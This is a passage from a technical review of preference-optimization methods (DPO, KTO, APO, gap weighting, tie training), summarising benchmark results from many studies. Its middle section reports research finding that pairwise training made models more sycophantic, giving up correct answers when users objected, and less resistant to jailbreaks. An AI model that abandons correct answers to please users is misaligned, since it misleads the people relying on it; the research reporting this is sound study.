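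Qwen 2.5 3B is weak on average but not at mathematics. It scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 31.2 for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so many of its mathematical answers were probably better than Tülu's. Even Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 41.6 on MATH. The test is fairer on benchmarks where the smaller model has no clear advantage over Tülu. Llama 3.2 3B is slightly worse than Tülu on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics (75.7 against 76.0), yet training on its preferred responses raised Tülu's score to 81.5. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores about the same as Tülu on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and training on its data raised Tülu's score from 46.8 to 52.1.

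To study how the size of the quality gap between the two responses matters, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B, in every combination. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Tülu-3-8B-SFT's results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps made little further difference. The quality of the preferred responses mattered up to roughly Tülu's own level and not much beyond it. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and even the 72B model's responses improved Tülu less through SFT than the 3B model's did as preferred responses in DPO. However, Tülu had already been trained to imitate some very good responses, so it may have had little left to gain from SFT.

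Two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the winners and the 32B or the 14B model wrote the losers. DPO made both responses less likely, which some later losses try to prevent. Geng and colleagues suspect that this was especially harmful here because even the losers were much better than Tülu's usual answers, so training discouraged good behaviour. The quality gaps in these pairs were probably also small, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the losers' high quality. Either way, keeping pairs intact doesn't make it safe to make a good response less likely.

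The approach has since been used to train a major family of open models. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes how further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B "outright hurts" performance. But when the developers paired the same responses with much worse ones and trained on the pairs with DPO, the model improved on a wide range of benchmarks. Qwen3 32B is a fairly strong model, so its responses were poor only in that the Olmo model had nothing left to gain by imitating them.

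### Why two weak teachers can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. The classifier's weights define a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it labels each example yes or no according to which side of a boundary the example falls on. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Accuracy is perfect when the angle is zero and no better than guessing when it is a right angle.

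Two teachers label random examples. Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's labels and less likely to give the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. Where they disagree, the student moves toward the better teacher. On average, the student's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

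where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the better and the worse teacher, and dividing by their lengths leaves only their directions.

Suppose the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. The first teacher's direction then has a component of 0.59 along the correct direction, and the second teacher's has 0.31. The difference is 0.28, so the update moves the student partly in the correct direction. If the teachers were right only 40% and 30% of the time, their components would be −0.31 and −0.59, and the difference would still be 0.28. Imitating either of those teachers would move the student partly in the wrong direction, but an update based on the difference between them would still move it partly in the correct one.

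The rest of the update consists of the teachers' mistakes. With many dimensions, these are almost always close to perpendicular to the student's own mistakes, so they rarely reinforce them. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is right 80% of the time and the two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs will improve the student.

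The improvement may be tiny. If all the mistakes are at right angles, this student, which starts at 80% accuracy, can reach at most about 80.2%. Training also has to stop at the right time, because the teachers' mistakes accumulate too. If it never stopped, the student would end up about 57% accurate, worse than either teacher.

The theorem is less useful for explaining why SFT hurts. Under the same assumptions, briefly imitating the 70% teacher would also help the 80% student, because their mistakes are different. Imitation hurts in this example only if it continues long enough for the student to copy the teacher.

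Splitting the pairs would lose nothing under the theorem's loss, as with the linear version of KTO, because the loss is linear in the log-probabilities of the two teachers' labels and weights them equally. The proof doesn't extend to the curved losses that DPO and KTO use.

### Differences that aren't about quality

Two models differ in many ways besides quality, and training on pairs can exaggerate any of those differences. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests, than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It averages 57.6 on three tests of jailbreak resistance, compared with 71.1 for the 1.5B model. Training Tülu with the 3B model's responses as winners lowered its average from 90.1 to 74.7. Tülu 3's own preference data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts that the two datasets share may account for much of the drop.

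Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found stronger evidence in the 7B version of Olmo 3. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, objected to the answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%. In nearly half of the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%.

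Almost nothing in the data looks like this behaviour. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations, out of about 260,000 examples, in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Someone checking the preferred responses one at a time could reasonably label them all good and miss the tendency that the pairs would produce.

Style can cause similar trouble. Suppose one model writes all the winners and uses bullet points 80% of the time, and another writes all the losers and uses them 30% of the time. A classifier using only bullet points would identify the winner in 75% of pairs, without considering quality. More data from the same two models wouldn't help. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* and argue that it makes pairs from just two models less useful than Geng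 and colleagues' results suggest. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on data from many models, ranked by an AI judge, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When they replaced the responses with ones from a single larger and a single smaller model, the average change over several such pairings was −0.14.

Most of the larger models in that study were much stronger than the 1B model in training, so the experiment tests model size as a label more than it tests weak winners. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, compared two ways of labelling the same responses from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. When a reward model chose each winner, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 14.2 to 20.0. When Gemma's response always won, the score fell to 10.3. The reward model had preferred Mistral's response in about 30% of pairs, so the fixed rule probably added wrong preferences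 as well as a consistent difference in style.

Splitting the pairs wouldn't remove this kind of shortcut, because if one model wrote all the winners, every "good" row would still come from that model and every "bad" row from the other. Curci and colleagues found that drawing responses from more models helped most of the models they trained, even without a judge.

### Do better winners make better data?

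The title claim of the delta learning work seems to conflict with the finding by He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, that good winners matter a lot. Both studies trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO. He and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score responses from 17 models from 0 to 9, then sorted pairs by the winner's score: 8 or more, exactly 7, or 6 and below. They kept the distribution of quality gaps the same in each group, so a typical comparison set pairs scored 9 and 7 against pairs scored 3 and 1. Training on the group with the best winners beat training on the group with the worst by 9.35 points on average over six benchmarks, and by 17.1 on Arena Hard.

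Much of the conflict disappears if quality is measured relative to the model being trained. The same judge gave Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own responses an average score of 6.69, so the low-scoring winners were mostly worse than its usual output, and the high-scoring ones were better. Geng and colleagues similarly found that weak winners can help, but less than winners near Tülu's own level. Winners from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is well below Tülu, improved it by 2.1 points, while winners from the 3B model, which is about equal to it, improved it by 6.2.

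This explanation doesn't account for everything. He and colleagues got their best results from winners scoring at least 8, ahead of those scoring 7, although both are above Tülu's average. Geng and colleagues saw little benefit from better winners in that range. The tests also differed, as He and colleagues relied heavily on AI judges to assess chat responses, whereas most of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks have answers that a program can check. The 9.35-point difference is between the extremes. When He and colleagues added high-scoring winners to a recipe that already used moderate gaps, the average rose by only 1.4 points, from 42.6 to 44.0.

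The prompts may also be part of the explanation. A score of 5 could mean that the response is poor, or that the request was too vague for anyone to answer well. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, had GPT-4o rewrite weak prompts from UltraFeedback, and the model in training then wrote new responses to them. With Llama-3-8B and DPO, this raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 11.9 to 18.8. The same model wrote both responses in each pair before and after the rewriting, so the winners didn't need to become any better relative to its usual answers. The low-scoring group in He and colleagues' study probably contained more bad prompts, and its average of 6.69 for Tülu doesn't show how well Tülu would have answered those prompts.

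In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) judged each response relative to the model's other responses to the same prompt. They had a model write 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked out seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses can form 21 types of pair. Xiao and colleagues trained each of four models with DPO on each type, producing 84 trained models.

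None of the 84 models scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than the model it started from, including those trained on pairs whose winner was one standard deviation below the starting model's average and whose loser was two below. Both responses in those pairs are bad by the standard of the starting model's own output, but training on them with DPO did not lower the score.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.8 before DPO training. It reached 48.2 when trained on pairs with a winner two standard deviations above average and a loser two below, but only 34.6 when the loser was instead one standard deviation above average. That loser was better than about 84% of the model's own responses, so labelling it bad would be wrong. DPO still improved the model with these pairs, though the small gap between winner and loser seems to have made them much less informative.

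Xiao and colleagues found that, with a loser of suitable quality, results improved as the winner's reward rose. This is less direct evidence than He and colleagues' experiment, because a better winner also widens the gap between winner and loser. Both studies found that the gap could be too large. He and colleagues got the best results from gaps of 2 or 3 points out of 9, and Xiao and colleagues did better with a loser two standard deviations below average than with the very worst response. Geng and colleagues found that results levelled off instead of declining, but they measured the average gap in each dataset, which can hide a mix of large and small gaps.

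A better test of the relative-quality explanation would be to train several models of different strengths on He and colleagues' pairs. If the explanation is right, preferred responses that score 5 or 6 should be more useful to a model that averages 4 than to one that averages 7.

### The missing test of unpaired training

These experiments are good evidence that a preferred response can be useful for training even when it is poor. They are weaker evidence about the naive conversion, because nearly all of them compare DPO with SFT, and neither method trains on examples individually labeled good or bad.

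Blank and colleagues came closest to filling this gap. They trained the 7B Olmo model on the Olmo 3 preference data with KTO and five other methods that use both winners and losers. All six made the model at least as likely as DPO did to abandon correct answers. SFT on the winners increased this tendency less than half as much as DPO did. So KTO seems to learn a difference between the winners and the losers as groups, even when it is trained on each response separately, and doesn't simply imitate the winners.

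But Qwen3-32B, a strong model, wrote many of those winners, and the comparison between methods measured sycophancy instead of ability. Geng and colleagues tried one alternative to DPO on their weak pairs, SimPO, which doesn't need a reference model but still needs intact pairs. It raised Tülu's average to 62.4, against 63.4 with DPO. No published experiment appears to have run the decisive test, which is to train a model with KTO, or any other unpaired loss, on pairs whose winners are worse than its own output and then measure its general ability.

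The result would probably depend on KTO's settings. With equal weights on "good" and "bad" examples, KTO should benefit from the quality gap at first, as DPO does, but a higher weight on the "good" examples would move it closer to imitating the poor preferred responses. A useful experiment would run DPO, SFT and KTO on the Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B pairs, with several weights for KTO and a learning rate tuned for each method.

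## Experiments that change the conversion rule

Most alternatives to the naive conversion need information that a comparison doesn't contain, such as a rating of each response. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, keeps the pairs intact and needs only a judgment of whether the preferred responses are better or worse than what the model already writes. Its APO-zero version is for preferred responses that are better, and its APO-down version is for those that aren't.

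The table applies the main rules to the two prompts from earlier, where a response is good if it is worth more than 5. Both responses to prompt A are good, worth 8 and 6, and both responses to prompt B are bad, worth 4 and 2. "Up" means early training on the pair makes the response more likely, and "down" means it makes the response less likely.

| Rule | Extra information needed | A: 8 | A: 6 | B: 4 | B: 2 |
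|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive conversion | None | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| One threshold for all prompts, at 5 | A rating of each response | Up | Up | Down | Down |
| A threshold for each prompt, between its two responses | Ratings of the model's usual answers | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| Discard both-bad pairs | A verdict on the winner | Up | Down | – | – |
| Label both responses bad in both-bad pairs | A verdict on the winner | Up | Down | Down | Down |
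| Weight by quality gap | The size of the gap | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| Record a tie, if the judge calls one | A tie option | No push | No push | No push | No push |
| APO-zero | Whether winners beat the model | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| APO-down | Whether winners beat the model | Down, later | Down | Down, later | Down |

Weighting by quality gap doesn't separate the two prompts at all, because both gaps are 2.

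### Raising the winner or lowering both

With $R_w$ and $R_l$ again standing for the two scaled log-ratios, the APO losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(R_w) + \sigma(R_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(R_w) - \sigma(R_w - R_l)$$

APO-zero rewards the model for making the winner more likely and the loser less likely, while APO-down rewards it for making both less likely but lowering the loser's likelihood more.

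At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, and APO-zero pushes the winner up and the loser down with a force of 0.25 each. APO-down's two terms for the winner cancel out, so its first step lowers only the loser. Once $R_l$ has fallen to −2, the terms no longer balance, and the winner gets a net downward push of 0.25 − 0.105 = 0.145.

Like the naive conversion, APO-zero treats every winner as good and every loser as bad. Each term in its formula contains only one response, so splitting a pair changes nothing in the formula. On a complete pair with equal weights, it differs from KTO with $z_0$ fixed at zero only by a constant. APO-down can't be split because its second term depends on both responses.

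D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four datasets, all built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

- Off-policy pairs use UltraFeedback's existing responses, whose winners mostly came from models weaker than Llama.
- On-policy pairs contain two of Llama's own responses, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge.
- Revised pairs have a Llama response as the loser and GPT-4-turbo's lightly corrected version of it as the winner. The researchers call this method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions, or CLAIR.
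- Stronger-winner pairs also have a Llama response as the loser, but a stronger model wrote the winner from scratch.

The experiment compared five training objectives on each dataset: DPO, SFT on the preferred responses, APO-zero, APO-down, and a form of KTO that keeps the pairs together. Each run made 18 passes through the data, with a test after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Separate runs split the pairs into single examples labeled good or bad and trained on them with either ordinary KTO or APO-zero.

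The table shows the average change in score over the 18 tests, first on the June 2024 version of the questions and then on the August 2024 version. Llama started at 41.45 on the June version and 40.5 on the August version.

| Training | Off-policy | On-policy | Revised | Stronger winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.7 / 2.9 | 0.6 / 2.7 | −1.7 / 2.8 | −6.9 / −4.4 |
| SFT on winners | −1.6 / 0.4 | −0.9 / 2.6 | −0.9 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 2.7 |
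| APO-zero | −2.0 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 |
| APO-down | 0.6 / 3.5 | 1.6 / 3.1 | −5.2 / −3.6 | −12.5 / 0.2 |
| KTO, pairs intact | −2.9 / 1.2 | −0.5 / 1.1 | 0.8 / 2.9 | −5.2 / 0.5 |
| KTO, pairs split | −2.7 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 4.1 | −4.7 / −1.2 |
| APO-zero, pairs split | −3.7 / 0.7 | 1.3 / 3.9 | −1.5 / 1.1 | −4.6 / 0.5 |

The results for the off-policy and revised pairs matched D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' predictions. When the winners were mostly weaker than the model, APO-down was the best objective. When the winners were corrected versions of the model's own answers, APO-zero was the best and APO-down made the model clearly worse. APO-zero on the revised pairs also produced the best model in the study, which scored 7.65 points above the original Llama on the June questions. That figure is the highest of 18 tests, so it is somewhat inflated. Just over half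 of the gain came from trivia questions, and the model got worse on questions drawn from MMLU.

On the on-policy pairs, APO-zero had the better peak score and APO-down had the better average. The winners in these pairs were only slightly better than Llama's usual answers, so the two losses should produce only slightly different results.

The stronger-winner pairs don't fit the rule. Their winners should have been better than Llama's answers, so the rule favors APO-zero, but APO-zero lowered the scores and only SFT raised them on both sets of questions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to differences within the pairs that are unrelated to quality. The two responses in a revised pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, against 24% in a stronger-winner pair. When responses differ in many ways, even a correct label doesn't identify which differences made the winner better.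 The scores on this dataset were also erratic, and the results for each APO loss differed by more than 9 points between the June and August questions.

On the off-policy pairs, DPO did better than APO-zero and trailed APO-down by only 1.4 points on the June questions and 0.7 on the August ones. So an ordinary loss that doesn't specify whether the winner's probability should rise or fall achieved most of APO-down's advantage over APO-zero. On held-out pairs, DPO behaved at first like APO-zero and later like APO-down.

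Some of the SFT figures for June are doubtful. The on-policy and revised datasets have identical entries, and the reported average for the off-policy pairs is higher than the reported best.

### What splitting the pairs changed

In the unpaired runs, KTO had the higher average on the off-policy and revised data, while APO-zero had the higher average on the other two datasets. This was true on both sets of questions. The losses differ only in that KTO estimates $z_0$, which made its training 40% to 54% slower. Neither loss uses information about which responses are truly good.

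The rows for intact and split pairs are more relevant to the conversion. KTO did better with split pairs in seven of the eight comparisons. Splitting a pair didn't remove any information that the paired form of KTO had used to judge quality, since both forms raise the winner and lower the loser relative to the same kind of reference point. The comparison still suggests that splitting pairs does not generally hurt performance.

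APO-zero uses the same loss on intact and split pairs, but on the revised data its average gain on the June questions was 2.9 points with intact pairs and −1.5 with split ones. The labels were also the same, so they can't explain the difference. A possible explanation is that the two halves of a revised pair share a lot of text. When both halves are in the same batch, their effects on the shared text largely cancel, but when they are in different batches, each update changes the model before the other can correct it. However, the on-policy responses are nearly as similar to one another, and APO-zero did better on that data with split pairs. If the batch size stayed at 16 examples, the split runs also took twice as many steps. Such details, or chance, can evidently produce differences of several points, so a gain of one or two points from a new conversion rule may not be due to the rule.

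D'Oosterlinck and colleagues chose one loss for each dataset. They suggest instead scoring the responses with a reward model before training, then choosing a loss for each pair. A pair of bad responses could then use APO-down, and a pair with a good winner could use APO-zero.

### The threshold that training needs

DPO's derivation already contains a threshold for each prompt, the rescaling term $\beta \log Z(x)$. The best possible model under the drift penalty makes a response more likely than the reference model does only if the response's reward is greater than this term. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, use this to define an ideal label:

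$$\text{make } y \text{ more likely if } r(x,y) > \tau^*(x), \qquad \tau^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's answers to the prompt. The threshold $\tau^*(x)$ is therefore a kind of average of those answers' rewards, weighted toward the highest.

If the reference model writes only the two responses in each example pair, equally often, and $\beta$ is 1, the ideal threshold is about 7.4 on prompt A and 3.4 on prompt B. The naive conversion then gets all four labels right. The response worth 4 is correctly labeled good even though no user would accept it. The probabilities of the model's answers add up to one, so a model that can write only responses worth 4 or 2 improves by writing the better one more often.

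If the model usually wrote answers worth 7 on prompt B, the threshold would be about 7, and training should make both the 4 and the 2 less likely. APO-down is meant for this case. Whether a "good" label harms preference training therefore depends on the model's other answers to that prompt, and a person's standard of acceptability can be the wrong threshold.

One could estimate $\tau^*(x)$ by sampling several answers from the reference model and scoring them. This would take a lot of compute and could be unreliable, because a single excellent answer dominates the average when $\beta$ is small. Bai and colleagues instead use one threshold for the whole dataset, usually the median score. They acknowledge that separate thresholds might work better when scores vary a lot between prompts. In the example, the median of 8, 6, 4 and 2 is 5, so this threshold labels both responses to prompt A good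 and both responses to prompt B bad.

A plain threshold also discards the preference between two responses on the same side of it. Bai and colleagues recover some of this by giving each example the weight

$$w = 1 + c\,|s - \tau|$$

where $s$ is its score, $\tau$ is the threshold and $c$ is a setting. If $c$ is 1 and the threshold is 5, the 8 gets a weight of 4 and the 6 a weight of 2. Training still makes both more likely, but it pushes the 8 harder. The loss itself is cross-entropy on the scaled log-ratio, much like BCO's loss without the shift.

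### Tests of a single threshold

Bai and colleagues tested their method on image and video generators, so the results may not carry over to language models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored higher than Diffusion-KTO, the earlier adaptation of KTO by Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, on all 15 combinations of three prompt sets and five automatic scores. The leads were small. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, for example, the average ImageReward score was 0.67 for Bai and colleagues' method, 0.64 for Diffusion-KTO, and 0.11 for the model before either was applied.

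Bai and colleagues scored each training image by counting its wins in human comparisons. They report exactly the same numbers of good and bad images as the earlier study, which called an image good if anyone had ever preferred it. The improvement over Diffusion-KTO must therefore come from the loss, the weights or the training settings rather than from better labels.

The counts also don't match the stated rule. A median threshold that treats ties as good should label at least half of the images good, but only 26% are labeled good.

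Moving the threshold changed the results a lot, but the labels improved the model at every threshold tested. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, the untrained model's ImageReward was 0.16. After training, it was 0.58 with the threshold at the 10th percentile, 0.66 at the 30th, 0.69 at the median, and 0.44 at both the 70th and the 90th.

This is weaker evidence about label accuracy than it looks, because moving the threshold changes the balance between good and bad examples as well as which images are mislabelled, and Bai and colleagues didn't reweight the two classes to compensate. The thresholds themselves are also unclear. If nearly three quarters of the images never won a comparison, the first four percentiles of the win count would all be zero, so the test must have used some finer score.

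Bai and colleagues also ran an experiment that started with a separate score for each video instead of comparisons. They trained a small video generator, Wan 1.3B, and rated its output with the VideoReward model, where higher scores are better. The original model scored −2.09, compared with −1.69 after SFT, −1.37 after KTO and −1.18 after the threshold method. VideoReward seems to have supplied both the training scores and the final evaluation, so part of the improvement may come from the generator fitting VideoReward's scoring biases.

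None of these tests compares converted labels with labels that people gave to each response separately. Bai and colleagues used both comparisons and separate scores for image generation, but with different images and different versions of Stable Diffusion. The separate scores also came from reward models rather than people.

### Labelling both responses bad

Someone who knows that the winner of a pair is unacceptable could label both responses bad. The labels would then be true, and KTO would train the model to make both responses less likely. Rho and Lee use this rule when judges reject every response, though they apply it to evaluation data.

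The drawback is that two "bad" labels don't show which answers should become more likely. On prompt B, they lower the probability of the 4 and the 2 by the same amount at first, and that probability goes to whatever other answers were already likely. This helps if those answers are mostly better. If they are mostly worse, raising the probability of the 4 would have been more useful, even though its "good" label is false.

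Training on dispreferred responses alone has the same weakness but avoids making a harmful winner more likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cite two such methods, and APO-down is a partial test because it starts by lowering the probability of only the losers. It helped on the off-policy pairs but did damage on the revised pairs, where it went on to lower good winners as well. A safety developer whose winners are all harmful has a stronger case for lowering both responses than one whose winners are merely dull, because a refusal is usually available as an alternative and the model may already be able to give one.

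### Discarding pairs

A simpler response to a both-bad pair is to leave it out. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, did this while training small models to transcribe scanned documents, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. For each of 23,726 documents they had five transcriptions, four from models and one reference, which made 237,260 possible pairs. An AI judge scored each transcription from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, precision, formatting and structure, and the researchers averaged the four scores. They then applied three rules:

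| Better transcription's score | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 800 | Discard the pair |
| 800 to 899 | Keep it if the gap is at least 400 |
| 900 or more | Keep it if the gap is at least 200 |

About 21% of the pairs remained. Cardoso and colleagues introduced the first rule because two poor responses give DPO no reliable target, and the other two because small gaps can make DPO's updates conflict.

Together, the rules remove both-bad pairs and every pair in which both transcriptions score above 800. Every remaining winner scores at least 800. If the winner is in the middle band, the loser scores below 500, and if the winner is in the top band, the loser scores at most 800. The naive conversion would therefore give nearly all the remaining transcriptions the correct label for a threshold of 800, according to the judge's own scores.

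Cardoso and colleagues kept the pairs together and trained with DPO. They especially wanted to stop the models from repeating the same text in a loop, so they kept looping transcriptions as losers wherever they could. On a benchmark of 496 pages, the loop rate fell from 1.61% to 0.20% (eight pages to one) for one 3B model and from 16.13% to 4.03% for a 4B Gemma model. Transcription quality stayed about the same for most models and fell for one.

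This result is hard to attribute to the discarding rules, because there was no run on unfiltered pairs. Training on many rejected outputs that loop would probably have reduced looping even without a minimum score for the preferred output. Transcription also suits the method unusually well, because each page has a reference text and a top score has a clear meaning.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test of discarding in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*. They trained Gemma-7B with DPO on two datasets, removing the pairs with the smallest gaps. The gaps come from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and from votes on Reddit comments in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They scored the model out of 10 on MT-Bench.

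| Dataset | Pairs kept | Share of data | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | All | 100% | 7.40 |
| UltraFeedback | Gap above 0 | 94% | 6.93 |
| UltraFeedback | Gap above 1 | 58% | 7.03 |
| UltraFeedback | Gap above 2 | 35% | 7.07 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | All | 100% | 6.49 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Gap above 1 | 83% | 6.76 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Gap above 2 | 74% | 7.04 |
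| Stanford Human Preferences | Gap above 5 | 57% | 7.08 |

On the Reddit data, removing 43% of the pairs raised the score by 0.59. The discarded pairs were probably doing harm, since a difference of one or two votes is weak evidence of which comment is better. On UltraFeedback, every cut lowered the score.

On UltraFeedback, though, removing the 6% of pairs with equal ratings lowered the score by 0.47 points, more than removing 65% of the data did. Pairs with equal ratings have an arbitrary winner, so they are unlikely to be that valuable. More likely, scores in this setup can vary by several tenths of a point by chance. Kim and colleagues also reported the checkpoint that did best on MT-Bench, so each figure partly reflects luck.

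Filtering by the gap between two responses' scores doesn't identify pairs in which both are bad, since two good responses can score as close together as two bad ones. Discarding pairs with a low-scoring winner targets false "good" labels, and discarding pairs with a high-scoring loser targets false "bad" ones.

### Weighting by the size of the gap

Kim and colleagues' main proposal keeps every pair but replaces the certainty that the winner is better with a probability. If the rated gap between the responses is $m$, the target is

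$$p = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting that controls how quickly a larger gap becomes a near-certain preference. The loss is then the ordinary DPO loss with probability $p$ and the DPO loss for the reversed pair with probability $1-p$.

With $\gamma$ at 1.1, the value used for UltraFeedback and Gemma-7B, a gap of 1 gives a target of 75% and a gap of 3 gives 96%. At the start of training, the gradient for the first pair is half of DPO's, the gradient for the second is 93% of DPO's, and a pair with no gap has a gradient of zero. The target also sets a finite stopping point, whereas DPO's implied target of 100% is reachable only if the two log-ratios move infinitely far apart.

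| Model | Data | DPO | Weighted by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B | Stanford Human Preferences | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | Stanford Human Preferences | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The differences on UltraFeedback are small enough to be due to chance, but those on the Reddit data are larger. On the Reddit data, ordinary DPO made the 7B model worse than it was after SFT (6.84), while gap weighting made it better. Gap weighting also did slightly better than discarding the closest pairs, and it keeps all the data.

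As a control, Kim and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback with targets softened by the same fixed amount for every pair, which limits overfitting but adds no information about the gaps. The score fell from 7.40 to 7.12. So softer targets alone don't explain the result, though the new method also had an extra setting, $\gamma$, to tune for each dataset and model size.

This is evidence that discarding the gap does harm when the judgements are noisy. But DPO discards it too, so the harm isn't specific to absolute labels. For KTO, Kim and colleagues suggest weighting each example by $\sigma(s - \text{median score})$, but they don't test this. As written, the formula would give the worst "bad" responses the smallest weights. If the sign of the difference is reversed for responses labelled bad, a response near the median gets a weight of about one half and a clear case gets a weight near one.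 These weights would reduce the influence of the labels most likely to be wrong, as Bai and colleagues' weights do.

Weighting by class is much less precise, because KTO's $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ change the influence of all good or all bad labels together. A developer who suspects that most "bad" labels are false can lower $\lambda_U$, but this weakens the correct ones by the same factor and moves training closer to imitating the preferred responses.

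### Training on ties

Some both-good and both-bad pairs are ties. In one UltraFeedback pair, both responses correctly describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both 8.5. The dataset still lists one as the winner, so the conversion would label the other bad.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, train on such pairs as ties. They use the Rao-Kupper model described earlier and write its tie parameter as $\theta = e^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. At that setting two equally good responses tie about 24% of the time. If $\mu$ is the difference between the two scaled log-ratios, the losses are

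$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{winner}} = -\log \sigma(\mu - \alpha)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\log \frac{e^{2\alpha} - 1}{(1 + e^{\mu+\alpha})(1 + e^{-\mu+\alpha})}$$

The loss for a tie is lowest when $\mu$ is zero. This loss has no effect at the start of training, but later it pulls the two responses back together if they have drifted apart, whereas DPO would keep pushing them apart. The loss for a clear winner is DPO's with a margin added, and its first push is about 24% stronger than DPO's.

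Guo and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different shares of ties, treating equal GPT-4 scores as ties. These are the MT-Bench scores:

| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

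TODO scored higher than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but on Mistral its lead was largest when the data had no ties. That lead came entirely from the margin, and adding ties lowered Mistral's score under both methods. On Llama, making 20% of the pairs ties raised TODO's score by 0.17. The Mistral pattern was stronger in the average over six knowledge and reasoning tests, where TODO scored 71.0 and DPO 66.2 with no ties, and replacing 20% of the pairs with ties added only 0.15 to TODO's score.

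The training sets were all the same size, so each tie replaced a pair with a clear winner. This puts ties at a slight disadvantage, because in practice a developer would usually already have the tied pairs and be deciding whether to keep them.

Training on ties worked better with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on these votes and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. Without ties, DPO was slightly more accurate than TODO, at 77.5% against 76.8%. When ties made up 17% of the data, TODO rose to 78.5% and DPO fell to 76.3%. TODO had no advantage without ties, so the margin alone doesn't explain its lead.

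The same comparison included KTO, presumably with one response in each tied pair labelled good and the other bad. Half or more of those labels would be false by the judge's scores whenever the threshold puts both responses on the same side. Yet the ties had almost no effect on KTO. On UltraFeedback, its accuracy went from 73.8% without ties to 74.3% with 20% ties, and its MT-Bench score from 5.63 to 5.61. On the Arena votes, its accuracy was 74.8% with and without ties.

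KTO did worse than DPO in most of these tests, so this result isn't a reason to prefer KTO. But the result is what one would expect if the winner of a tied pair is arbitrary, because the false labels then have no consistent direction and mostly cancel over many pairs. False labels with a pattern, such as a "bad" for every plainly worded answer, wouldn't cancel, and a tie option would help only if judges used it for those pairs.
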